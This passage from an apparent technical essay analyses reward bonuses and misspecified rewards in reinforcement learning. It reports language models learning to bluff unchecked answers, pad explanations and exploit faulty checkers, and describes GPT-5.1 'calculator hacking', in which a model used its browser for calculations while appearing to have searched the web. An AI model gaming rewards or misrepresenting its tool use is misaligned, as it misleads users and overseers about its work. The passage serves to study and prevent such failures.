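| Llama, other health questions | 20% / 15% | 32% / 36% |

The penalties clearly reduced the two behaviours in Qwen. The results for Llama were mixed, and its violation rate on questions like those in training was only 3% before any training. Accuracy also varied widely, especially for Qwen, so the changes in accuracy are weak evidence.

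The test for violations used the same similarity and word-count rules as the penalties. A model could lower its violation score by rewording a bare answer, and a well-reasoned response might lose points for ending with "the answer is". Fifteen human judges preferred the responses of the Llama model trained with penalties to those of the untrained model, but other parts of the training may have been the reason.

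A quick guess is also a better strategy here than in the earlier example, because a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) argues that rewarding these lucky guesses reinforces flawed reasoning, and recommends using wrong options that match the mistakes a model is likely to make. Lucky guesses are still rewarded even if the designer removes every format bonus, because the checker grades only the letter.

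### Partial credit

Partial credit for code can create the same choice between a safe reward and a risky one. Suppose a program's reward is the fraction of ten tests it passes. A shortcut that handles only the easy inputs always passes six, while an attempt at a general solution passes all ten 30% of the time and otherwise crashes, passing none. The shortcut earns 0.6 and the attempt averages 0.3, although only the attempt ever solves the problem. If the reward were 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, the attempt would still average 0.3, but the shortcut would earn 0. In practice, failed general solutions often pass some tests, which makes partial credit less harmful than in this example.

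If the model edits the program over many steps, the designer could instead use the fraction of tests passed as a potential. This doesn't change which policy is best, but it helps only if the algorithm assigns credit to individual edits.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a closely related choice by showing a model short Python functions and asking whether each was correct. The model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which earned a reward r if the checker confirmed it. It could also answer "correct" and earn a smaller reward b without any check. Half of the functions were correct, but the model earned b for answering "correct" even when the function was buggy.

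If the model's counterexamples succeed with probability p, looking for bugs earns pr on average. That beats the bluff when

pr / b > 1

One of Bottman and Oblomkov's models initially found a valid counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts, so with r = 1, the reward for the unchecked answer has to be less than 0.735. This is a simpler form of the earlier comparison between attempts and guesses. They mostly used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the relative sizes of the rewards mattered in every group. They note that dividing by it moves the threshold.

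They tested the rule in seven settings, including logic puzzles and a choice between answering a mathematics problem and saying "I don't know". No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. Some runs slightly below 1 also avoided this, because the model got better at finding valid evidence before bluffing became dominant. In one set of logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, four runs first moved towards bluffing but then recovered, and ended with honest answers on 68–85% of the puzzles where bluffing was possible.

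A control experiment supports that explanation. In it, honest answers were rewarded at random, at the model's initial success rate, so getting better at the task brought no extra reward. The average rewards were the same at the start, but every control run below the threshold collapsed into bluffing. A forecast based on the initial averages in the table of attempts and guesses can therefore be wrong if attempts improve quickly enough.

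Rewarding the checked answer much more heavily isn't safe either. At a ratio of 3, two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. Starting with a large reward for checked answers and reducing it after the model had improved worked better. On harder logic puzzles, this kept the model at least 67% honest in three runs at a ratio of 0.92. In runs that used 0.92 from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15%, and it was no higher than 47% in any of them after 160 training steps.

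### Rewards for reasoning steps

A designer can also reward parts of the reasoning instead of waiting for the final answer. *VeriLogic* (2026), for example, has a model consider lines of argument for and against a claim, and scores its verdict on each line separately from the proof. This gives more feedback than one score for the whole response. But the checks cover only explicit verdicts and proofs, so a mistake in the ordinary prose between them can go unnoticed.

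Whether such rewards work depends heavily on how well they measure a good step. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where they could measure this exactly. A program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the data's destination. The model has to state the decision and cite the features that explain it. The researchers could compute every possible decision, so they knew which features mattered in each case.

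The model had 4 billion parameters and trained for 150 steps. The true score, which started at 0.731, combines how many of the cited features matter with how many of the necessary features the model cites.

| Reward during training | Reward reported at the end | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score for the reasons | same as the true score | 0.871 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to explain the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
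| Share of the necessary features cited | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Correct decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The exact score produced a clear improvement. The second reward didn't penalise irrelevant features, so the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. The third reward had the same weakness. With the reward for the decision alone, nearly every response soon stated the right decision, so all the responses in a group earned the same reward and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

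In repeat runs, training with the reward for sufficient features always ended with a lower true score than training with the exact reward, but the size of the difference varied. The researchers could predict the problem before training by scoring pairs of explanations with each reward. The reward for sufficient features scored the worse explanation higher in about 21% of pairs, and the reward for the decision alone did no better than chance. Designers can run the same test on other tasks if they have some examples that experts have judged carefully.

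Here the designers wanted accurate reasons for their own sake, so the exact score belongs in the true reward. When only the final answer matters, a reward for good steps is a bonus, and it can reinforce the wrong behavior even if it measures the steps perfectly. For instance, a model might write many easy, correct steps and never reach an answer.

### Curiosity in text

Curiosity bonuses are also an option when a language model keeps giving similar answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that training language models on random rewards with clipping mainly changes the entropy of their responses. It recommends using entropy to stabilise training, not to replace a reward that carries information about the task.

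GRPO would make a novelty bonus harder to control than a format bonus. If eight wrong answers have novelty scores of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.08, the most unusual gets an advantage of about 1.53. Scores from 1 to 8 give the same result, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A format bonus drops out once all the responses are formatted, but some responses will nearly always be more unusual than others, and the supply of unusual wrong answers is unlimited. A designer could subtract the average without dividing by the standard deviation, so that the bonus has less effect as it shrinks. The extra variety would be worth the remaining distraction only if it led to correct answers often enough.

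### Errors in the checker

A model can also earn undeserved reward because the correctness checker is wrong. For example, code may pass every test but fail on an input that the tests omit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes models that had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The models often just listed each example's label, and the checker accepted this because it tested only those examples. Removing a format bonus wouldn't fix either problem.

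Random checker errors may do little damage. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some of the correct answers used in training with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the answers replaced, test results in most settings stayed close to those from training with only correct answers. Errors that a model can trigger deliberately are more dangerous because it can learn to trigger them more often.

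Moya and colleagues worked out when this raises the reward but lowers correctness. If p is the share of responses the checker accepts and q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, the share of correct responses is p(1 − q), assuming the checker never rejects a correct one. If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 10% to 30%, the reward rises by a fifth, but the share of correct responses falls from 45% to 42%.

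Recording the correctness score separately shows when a format bonus is harmful, provided the checker that produces the score is sound. A faulty checker makes the score itself wrong, and Moya and colleagues prove that the checker's errors can't be detected from the training record, because the record would be the same if every accepted answer were correct.

Detecting the errors requires information from outside the checker, such as an expert's judgement of a sample of accepted answers. Moya and colleagues used such judgements to correct the training updates. In their experiment with a language model, the checker's reward had been rising while correctness fell, and the correction reversed that fall.

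## Rewards for tool use and style in deployed models

Most of the experiments so far tested agents on tasks much like the ones they had trained on. A language model in public use also answers millions of prompts unlike its training tasks, and habits from training can appear in any of them. OpenAI has documented two such habits in its GPT-5 series. One model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, and several models mentioned goblins far too often.

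### A calculator in the browser

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call the first habit "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It appeared in November 2025 with GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its browser tool only to do a calculation but behaved as though it had searched for something. A user could then believe that the model had checked its answer against the web when it hadn't.

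OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes this as reward hacking. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, write that the model "learned to invoke search superficially". Both descriptions suggest that some reward in training favoured using the tool, whether or not the model found anything with it. The researchers don't identify that reward in any of these three works. It could have been a deliberate bonus for searching or an unintended reward, such as one caused by a bug in the training code.

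The model would have had the same incentive in both cases. Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the browser. If the model already gets a type of question right 90% of the time, answering directly earns 0.9 on average, and also running a pointless calculation in the browser raises this to 1.0. A real search earns no more than that unless it improves the answer, and it earns less if the pages mislead the model. On questions where searching raises accuracy from 50% to 80%, a real search earns 0.9 and a pointless calculation earns 0.6. The best policy is therefore to search when it improves accuracy and to run a pointless calculation when it doesn't.

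Shrinking the 0.1 might not remove the incentive. With GRPO, the size of a format bonus cancels out when every answer in a group is wrong, which happens mainly on hard questions. The size of a tool-use bonus would also cancel out when every answer is correct, so the problem would affect easy questions too.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of a later model, lists the habit as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The name suggests a second incentive. If the model has to cite sources after a search but not after a calculation, calculating is the easiest way to use the tool. This is a guess, because OpenAI doesn't explain the name in the card.

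### How often it happened

OpenAI gives the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 only as a point on a chart of the GPT-5 series, but describes it as the highest rate of misaligned behaviour on that chart. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts in 322 of every 100,000 responses, so calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 presumably occurred in more than one response in 310.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a rough upper limit on how often calculator hacking occurs. Automated monitors that read the models' reasoning flagged deception in 7.7% of ordinary use for GPT-5.1 and 1.6% for GPT-5.2. These percentages include every kind of deception, from invented citations to reward hacking, and OpenAI doesn't report calculator hacking separately.

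The habit persisted after GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues measured 11.0 cases per 100,000 responses in GPT-5.2 and 35.2 in GPT-5.4, or about one response in 2,800. They don't explain the increase. GPT-5.4 may have learned the habit from data generated by earlier models, or a reward may have reinforced it again.

### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues propose a way to catch such habits before release. They take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, remove the last answer from each, and have the new model write a replacement. They then run an automated audit of the replacements to find unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and use another model to count how often each kind occurs. They tested this method on GPT-5.1 after its release and concluded that the audit would have found calculator hacking beforehand.

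Replaying old conversations with a new model can reveal calculator hacking even if no designer thought to list it as a possible behaviour and the old conversations contain no examples of it. Sheahan and Carroll replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024 between people and much older models, and GPT-5.1 hacked the calculator about as often as it does in actual use.

Replays are less reliable for predicting how often a habit will occur. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 21 times as high. This was the largest error among the 20 behaviours in the study, and Williams and colleagues attribute it mainly to differences between the replay system and the live service. OpenAI had concluded from an earlier version of the forecasts that very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely. Calculator hacking then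 became three times as common as in GPT-5.2, although it was still rare.

### Goblins

The second habit, mentioning goblins and gremlins, was harmless enough that nobody was looking for it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was too familiar with them, and staff began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so these percentages don't show how often a typical user would have seen either word.

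The creatures became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option was "Nerdy", whose instructions called for playful language and enthusiasm for science. This personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Per response, that is about 78 times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT.

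The instructions explain part of this difference. But mentions of goblins had become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was strengthening the habit. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the responses with those words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

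That figure is a share of datasets, and OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were. The comparison also doesn't show whether mentioning the creatures itself raised the score. Responses that mention goblins may be more playful in other ways, and the playfulness may have raised it instead. A direct test would replace the goblin in a response with something ordinary, leave the rest unchanged and score it again, but OpenAI describes no such test. Either would have led the model to mention goblins more often, because training makes high-scoring responses more likely as a whole, including words that contributed nothing to the score.

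### Beyond the Nerdy personality

The reward applied only when the model trained with the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training with and without those instructions, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If mentions with the instructions tripled, for example, mentions without them also roughly tripled, from a much lower level.

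OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the personality training to everything else. The two rates rose together, which is good evidence for this, though some other reward could have raised both. Training a second model without the personality reward would settle the question, but OpenAI doesn't mention doing this.

The habit could also spread through the data used for later training. Developers often collect responses that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use them for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. If some of the examples mention goblins, the model learns to mention them more often, and some of its new responses may become examples in turn. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that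 most mentions of frogs were justified.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. The drop was to be expected, since that personality had produced two-thirds of them, and it didn't require any change to the model. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet reports that the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

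OpenAI resorted to an instruction for Codex. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that GPT-5.5 was told twice never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Such an instruction can suppress the words, but it doesn't remove the habit from the network. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the model to mention goblins again.

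The replay audits did not flag the goblins, because Williams and colleagues were checking for misalignment, which doesn't include mentioning goblins in metaphors. They found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's conversations from 12 to 26 March, although users had noticed the goblins by then.

### Outside the scope of the theorems

The policy-invariance theorems compare the best policies for one fixed task with and without an added reward term. One could apply them here by treating all the prompts ChatGPT receives as a single task, with the personality instructions as part of the state and each response as a separate attempt. A reward that applies only under the Nerdy instructions then can't change the optimal policy for prompts without them.

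The habit spread anyway because a language model uses the same network for every prompt, so an update that makes goblins more likely in one conversation can make them more likely in others. An agent with a table of separate estimates for each prompt could learn to mention goblins under one set of instructions and nowhere else.

Other rewards did little to discourage the habit. A correct answer to a programming question usually earns the same reward whether or not it mentions a goblin, so a model that mentions one in every correct answer may still be optimal. When many policies are optimal, a theorem can guarantee that the set of optimal policies stays the same, but not which of them the model will learn. The same is true of a pointless calculation alongside a correct answer, if the reward depends only on the answer.

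Potential-based shaping could not have replaced the personality reward, for the same reason that it can't reproduce a format bonus. It would have favoured neither goblins nor a nerdy style.

The theorems also don't cover what happens when one model's responses become another model's training data. In that case, a designer who removes a suspect bonus and keeps training also has to check the data, because a new model can pick up the rewarded habit by imitation without receiving the reward.

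### Were these rewards bonuses?

A reward passes the test for a bonus if the designer would remove it once learning was finished. A reward for opening the browser passes, since nobody wants to reward searches that find nothing. If OpenAI added it to teach the model to search, it was an ordinary bonus that went wrong, but if it came from a bug, it was a mistake in the proxy reward, because nobody chose it as an aid to learning.

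If the model was rewarded for searching because of a bug, the designer can correct the code and lose nothing. But if the reward was a deliberate bonus, the designer still has to teach the model to search, perhaps by rewarding a search only when the answer uses something it found.

The personality reward fails the test because OpenAI wanted a playful style from the Nerdy personality and would have kept wanting it for as long as users could choose that option. In conversations with that personality, the style was part of the true reward, so the fault probably lay in how the personality reward measured it. Lowering that reward's weight would have reduced mentions of goblins but also weakened the rest of the personality. OpenAI doesn't describe how it calculated or weighted the reward, so it is hard to say what a better measure would have been.

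Even a good judge of individual responses might not have penalized the goblins. OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming, and a user who had chosen the Nerdy personality might well have enjoyed it. The joke became tiresome with repetition. If the reward scored each response separately, as is usual, it could not take that repetition into account and would have scored the tenth goblin as highly as the first.

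## Is an added bonus a different error from a wrong weight?

A smaller λ would have made the noisy television less attractive to a curious agent and the splits less rewarding for the two-legged robot, so every harmful bonus may seem to be a weight that somebody set too high. A designer who believes this will search for a better λ without considering whether to change the form of the term or delete it.

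### Nine faulty rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) divides faulty proxies into three types, illustrated with a city that wants short commutes and, to limit carbon emissions, little acceleration.

- Misweighting: the proxy and the true reward contain the same considerations but differ on their relative importance. For example, the city penalises acceleration too little.
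- Ontological error: the proxy uses different considerations to capture the same concept. For example, the city measures congestion by average speed instead of commute time.
- Scope error: the proxy measures the considerations over too small a domain. For example, the city measures speed only on highways, and congestion moves to local streets.

They then built nine faulty proxies in four simulations, trained agents on them and scored the agents with the true reward. They mostly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. "Abruptly" in the table means that once the networks passed a certain size, the agents' behaviour changed in kind and the true reward dropped sharply.

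| Task | Fault in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Scope | Yes, abruptly |
| Epidemic policy | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No |
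| Epidemic policy | Leaves out political cost | Ontological | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid (a video game) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Includes a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No |
| Insulin dosing | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes, but not abruptly |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway, and the proxy reward was average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Large networks stopped the car on the ramp, so its passengers never reached their destination. Stopping raised the average speed because the highway cars greatly outnumbered the stopped car and no longer had to make room for it.

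In Pan and colleagues' comparison, only one of the four misweightings lowered the true reward, compared with three of the four ontological errors. This doesn't show that misweighting is less harmful, because the researchers chose how wrong each weight was. The finding that the other three misweightings didn't lower the true reward also applies only to the agents they compared. When they trained an agent for longer on a Riverraid proxy that penalised jerky movement too little, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

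None of the nine faults was a term added to help an agent learn, so the experiments don't test bonuses directly. But two rows show how Pan and colleagues apply their definitions. The true reward for epidemic policy balances health, the economy and politics, and one proxy drops politics. They call this error ontological, although it could count as giving politics a weight of zero. They also call the shooting penalty ontological, although it could count as a term whose proper weight is zero. This second example is less clear because, in their fuller description, the proxy also replaces the game score with survival time. Agents trained on it shot less but survived longer, and scored points by passing checkpoints.

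### A bonus as a weight that should be zero

Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of two considerations, f₁ and f₂, and the designer adds a bonus B:

true reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + 0 × B

proxy reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + λ × B

The argument for treating this as a misweighting is short:

1. A bonus has a weight of zero in the true reward and a weight above zero in the proxy.
2. A term is misweighted if its weight in the proxy differs from its weight in the true reward.
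3. Every bonus is therefore misweighted.

The argument fits many of the cases so far. In the task with states A, B and G, the bonus for moving closer did harm only when it was larger than about 0.27, just as a penalty for lane changes does harm only when it is smaller than some level.

But it assumes that the true weight of the bonus is known to be zero. Knox and colleagues point out that the line between true and shaping rewards is unclear when nobody has stated the true objective, as in driving.

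The argument also assumes that B is a fixed feature of states and actions, so that one number can serve as its weight. Count bonuses and learned bonuses meet this assumption only if the state includes the agent's whole history, as Lidayan and colleagues propose. But a reward defined on histories ranks ways of learning, whereas the original question was which finished policy is best.

The claim that any difference in weight is a misweighting conflicts with Pan and colleagues' definition, which requires the proxy and the true reward to share the same considerations. A bonus is by definition something the designer doesn't care about. A defender of the argument can reply that the definition draws an arbitrary line. An agent that gives political cost a thousandth of its proper weight will usually behave much like one that ignores it, so why should the first be misweighting and the second ontological?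 Each policy's proxy return changes smoothly with λ, and nothing special happens at zero. (With GRPO something does, because even a tiny bonus can have the influence of a large one.)

If zero counts as a weight, this reply also makes misweightings of ontological and scope errors. In the ontological error, average speed has a weight of zero in the city's true reward and a positive weight in its proxy. In the scope error, traffic on local streets has a positive weight in the true reward and a weight of zero in a proxy that measures only highways. We could use "misweighting" this broadly, but the term would then no longer help anyone choose a repair.

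Potential-based shaping causes a different problem for the argument. A shaping term has a true weight of zero, so by the argument's standard a proxy that gives it a weight of 1,000 is badly misweighted. Yet the proxy still ranks every policy correctly, as it would with a weight of 1 or 10. Too much weight on a real consideration can change the ranking, since a large enough penalty for lane changes will stop a car from changing lanes at all. A designer therefore has to know the form of a term, as well as the difference in weight, to tell whether the difference does harm.

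### Rewarding a position or rewarding progress

How much the form matters is clearest with V*, the best return available from each state. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study proxies that mix V* into the reward:

proxy reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × V*

They ignore changes of scale and added constants, which don't affect the ranking of policies in their setting. A state that is only a step towards something good has a high V* but little or no true reward, so this proxy rewards it as if it were good in itself. The share β measures how much the proxy does this.

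Their example has three states and never ends, and the agent's score is its average reward per step. From a common state, which gives no reward, an attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes the agent to a stepping stone, where each step gives a reward of −1. From there the agent can stay or continue to the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state.

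Suppose the reward for the goal, M, is 100 and ε is 0.01. The best policy keeps moving and averages about 0.97 per step. The worst policy moves to the stepping stone and stays there, averaging −1. If the designer adds a bonus for being on the stepping stone, the worst policy gets the highest proxy reward once the bonus exceeds about 1.99, or 2% of M. Mixing in V* has the same effect once β is slightly above 2%. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed β, however small, the policy with the highest proxy reward has the lowest true reward if M is large enough and ε small enough.

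V* does no such harm when used as a potential. The agent then receives the change in V* at each step, which is zero when it stays put and averages zero over the long run under every policy. V* is therefore the best possible guide for potential-based shaping but a disastrous bonus when added directly. Changing the weight cannot turn one into the other, because the direct term rewards the agent for being in a promising position, while the potential-based term rewards it for getting there.

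Marklund and colleagues expect the problem when an agent can't visit highly rewarded states often but can stay in, or keep returning to, promising states that give little true reward. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and a real proxy is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and V*. But their description fits an agent that played Montezuma's Revenge with a reward learned from human feedback. The agent climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

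No designer had added a bonus for climbing. Marklund and colleagues' explanation is that people judge a short clip of play partly by what they expect to happen next, while standard training methods assume that they judge only the rewards within the clip. In their model, if people compare enough single moves in this way, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant. So the ladder case, like the circling bicycle, treats a means as an end, although only the bicycle's designers chose to add a term. The noisy television involves an added term, but watching it is not a means to anything. If bonuses are a separate type of error, defining that type by an added term would therefore include the bicycle and the television, while defining it by means treated as ends would include the bicycle and the ladder.

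### Terms meant for the learner

A wrong weight misstates what the designer wants. One reason to treat a bonus separately is that designers add it to compensate for the learner's limitations, not to describe what they want. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) developed this idea in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They separated the designer's goal from the reward the agent maximises, and searched for the reward that best serves that goal.

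In one experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it ate one, another appeared in a different corridor. The bird couldn't see a worm until it was standing on it, and had no memory of where it had just searched. The designer wanted it to eat as many worms as possible. The agent's reward was a weighted sum of eating and a recency bonus,

1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The table gives the average over 200 trials of 200,000 steps.

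| Agent | Weight on eating | Weight on recency | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 1 | 0 | 0.0086 |
| Moving at random | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 74.5 |
| Remembers where it has searched | not applicable | not applicable | 115.3 |

The reward with the true weights did far worse than random movement, and the best reward put almost seven times as much weight on a term the designer didn't value as on the goal. Distance from the true weights is therefore a poor measure of how bad this proxy is. The weights still matter, since Sorg and colleagues found the best reward by adjusting two of them, but the best weights depended on the bird's limitations as well as on the goal.

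The trouble with using purpose to separate the types is that designers can also change the weight of a real consideration for the learner's sake. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show why this can work. In the simplest version of their model, training raises an answer's score, which determines its probability, at a rate of

probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

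Suppose a model writes a correct program 1% of the time, a half-working one 30% of the time and a useless one otherwise, and that these are truly worth 1, 0.5 and 0. If the reward matches these values, it averages 0.16. Training pushes the model towards each kind of program at a rate equal to the program's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. At first, this rate is 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084 for the correct program and 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102 for the half-working one, which is about twelve times as high. If the designer instead gives half-working programs a reward of 0, the average falls to 0.01 and training pushes the model only towards the correct program.

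Shang and colleagues prove that training on the true reward can stall near mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time, so training on a proxy that undervalues those answers can raise the true reward faster. For example, a designer might give a half-working program zero reward despite valuing it. This puts the wrong weight on something the designer cares about, but it is done for the same reason as adding a bonus, to raise the true reward faster.

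Shang and colleagues classify reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial, according to their effect on learning. The same error can change groups if the starting policy or the algorithm changes. For example, a wrong reward for an answer the model almost never writes has little effect. The classification suits bonuses well, because whether a bonus helps also depends on the learner, but it does not distinguish a bonus from a wrong weight.

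### Changing sizes and different repairs

The useful size of a bonus often changes during training, while a passenger's wish for a smooth ride stays the same. Fading a bonus can correctly be described as reweighting, with λ as a function of time. But Pan and colleagues define misweighting as a departure from weights determined by what the designer wants, and a fading schedule is meant to suit the stage of training.

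Not every bonus needs to fade, either. The worms kept moving, so the bird had to keep exploring all its life. Many bonuses change in size, but that can't be what defines a bonus.

A more useful difference may be how a bonus's effect changes as the learner improves. In another version of the worm task, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of moves ahead. The recency bonus helped at intermediate planning depths, but not once the bird could plan eight moves ahead, which was enough to reach any worm. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, faulty rewards tended to do more harm as the agent became more capable. These results suggest that designers should reconsider a bonus when switching to a stronger learner, because the bonus may no longer help and could do more harm. However, the two sets of experiments used very different tasks, and neither measured both effects for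 the same bonus.

The best argument for treating an added bonus as a separate type of error is that some repairs do more than change its weight. Tuning or fading a bonus adjusts the weight, but rewriting it as a potential changes what earns the reward. PIES and ADOPS, which estimate the bonus's value separately from the task's, change how the agent uses the bonus. One could still describe these repairs as weights that vary with the state, the action and the time, but then almost any change to a reward would count as reweighting, and the category would again be too broad.

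Knox and colleagues make this distinction in their eight checks for faulty driving rewards, where unsafe shaping is one check and missing considerations and double-counted considerations are two others. They generally advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". They also say a designer may adjust a separately defined shaping term after seeing how the agent behaves, but should use such observations to change the true reward only if the change improves how it measures outcomes. This rule makes sense only if the designer keeps the shaping term separate from the true reward, since otherwise a weight chosen to speed up learning can be mistaken for a judgment about what matters.

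Some repairs don't fit neatly into one category. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), which rewards language models for varied answers, uses two safeguards against reward hacking. It caps the diversity bonus, which is close to changing its weight. It also gives the bonus only to correct answers, which resembles a correction of scope because variety among wrong answers no longer counts.

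### Bonuses as stand-ins for something useful

A third view is that a bonus measures something worthwhile other than the task reward. Lidayan and colleagues sort bonuses by whether they signal the value of information, the value of opportunity or both. The value of opportunity is the return an ideal learner could expect from its physical position with only its initial beliefs. For a robot that dribbles a ball, this value is higher when the robot is close to the ball. Count bonuses, prediction error and entropy bonuses signal the value of information, while bonuses for reaching subgoals signal the value of opportunity. Some terms work as warnings, such as a penalty for straining a robot's joints, which signals that a position is worse than the agent might assume.

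On this view, a bonus fails when it matches the underlying value badly, and all three of Pan and colleagues' types of error can occur in a bonus. Prediction error in front of a noisy television is an ontological error, because surprise is rewarded in place of useful information. An entropy bonus can be a misweighting. Lidayan and colleagues explain that trying a wider range of actions brings information, but too large a bonus makes the agent so random that it rarely reaches anything new. A novelty count that restarts every episode can be a scope error, because it leaves out what the agent learned in earlier episodes.

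This is more informative than saying that the true weight of every bonus is zero, because it tells the designer what to improve, but it doesn't cover everything. In the earlier example, a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors, and knowing the right door is worth 0.5. If a bonus measures this value perfectly, it gives the agent 0.5 on every step for as long as the agent knows the answer and hasn't opened a door. With γ = 0.99, waiting forever has a return of 50, while opening the right door gives 1. The agent therefore never collects the prize, even though the bonus measures the right thing, at the right size and over the whole task. If the same value is used as a potential instead, the agent receives a reward for finding out and gives it back when it opens the door, and waiting brings no gain.

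None of the three types therefore describes the fault in the door and the stepping stone, which is that the agent gets a reward at every step for having something whose value lies in what it leads to. Not every bonus has this fault, since potential-based bonuses don't, and some learned rewards have it even though nobody added a bonus. Identifying this fault is more useful than treating every bonus as a separate kind of error, because the fault has a specific repair, which is to reward changes in what the agent has instead.

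### Four cases compared

The table applies each view to four of the rewards from earlier sections.

| Reward | As a wrong weight | As a separate type | As a proxy for something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise, with a noisy TV | Weight should be zero, though the state must include the agent's history | Bonus, meant to make the agent explore | Ontological: surprise stands in for useful information |
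| Entropy bonus | Randomness has too high a weight | Bonus, often useful early and harmful later | Misweighting: variety brings some information but earns too much |
| Format reward | Too high if users need the format, otherwise should be zero | Bonus only if the format serves training alone | Ontological: a readable answer stands in for a serious attempt |
| Goblin reward | Creature words should have no weight of their own | Not a bonus, since OpenAI wanted the style | Ontological: creature words stand in for playfulness; perhaps also scope |

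Reducing the bonus's weight, λ, doesn't address the cause of the noisy television problem. The same λ multiplies the rewards for watching static and for entering a new room, so halving it halves both and leaves the television as attractive relative to the room as before. A λ small enough to keep the bonus from distracting the agent from its goal also weakens exploration. The bonus needs a better measure of what the agent can learn.

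Lowering the weight of the entropy bonus is often a reasonable fix, but how long it stays reasonable depends on what the agent still has to learn. Once the agent with 100 levers had found the one that gave a reward, it learned nothing useful from varying its choices further. Reweighting the format reward is the natural fix only when users need the format, because only then does the format itself matter.

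The goblin row is the least certain, because OpenAI didn't establish whether the creature words themselves raised the score. The error may also be one of scope if the reward judged one response at a time. None of the three views explains why the habit spread to other personalities, since even a perfectly weighted style reward could have spread a habit the same way.

### Where surveys of reward hacking put bonuses

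Recent surveys mostly classify reward hacking by what the model exploits, and don't give added bonuses their own class. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish four levels: surface features of an answer (such as formatting tricks, long-windedness and flattery), shortcuts in reasoning, weaknesses of the judge, and the tools or tests around the model. They argue that reward hacking arises because developers compress many human values into a simple score, so different behaviours can score the same. This explanation fits a consideration that the score leaves out better than a bonus that a designer adds.

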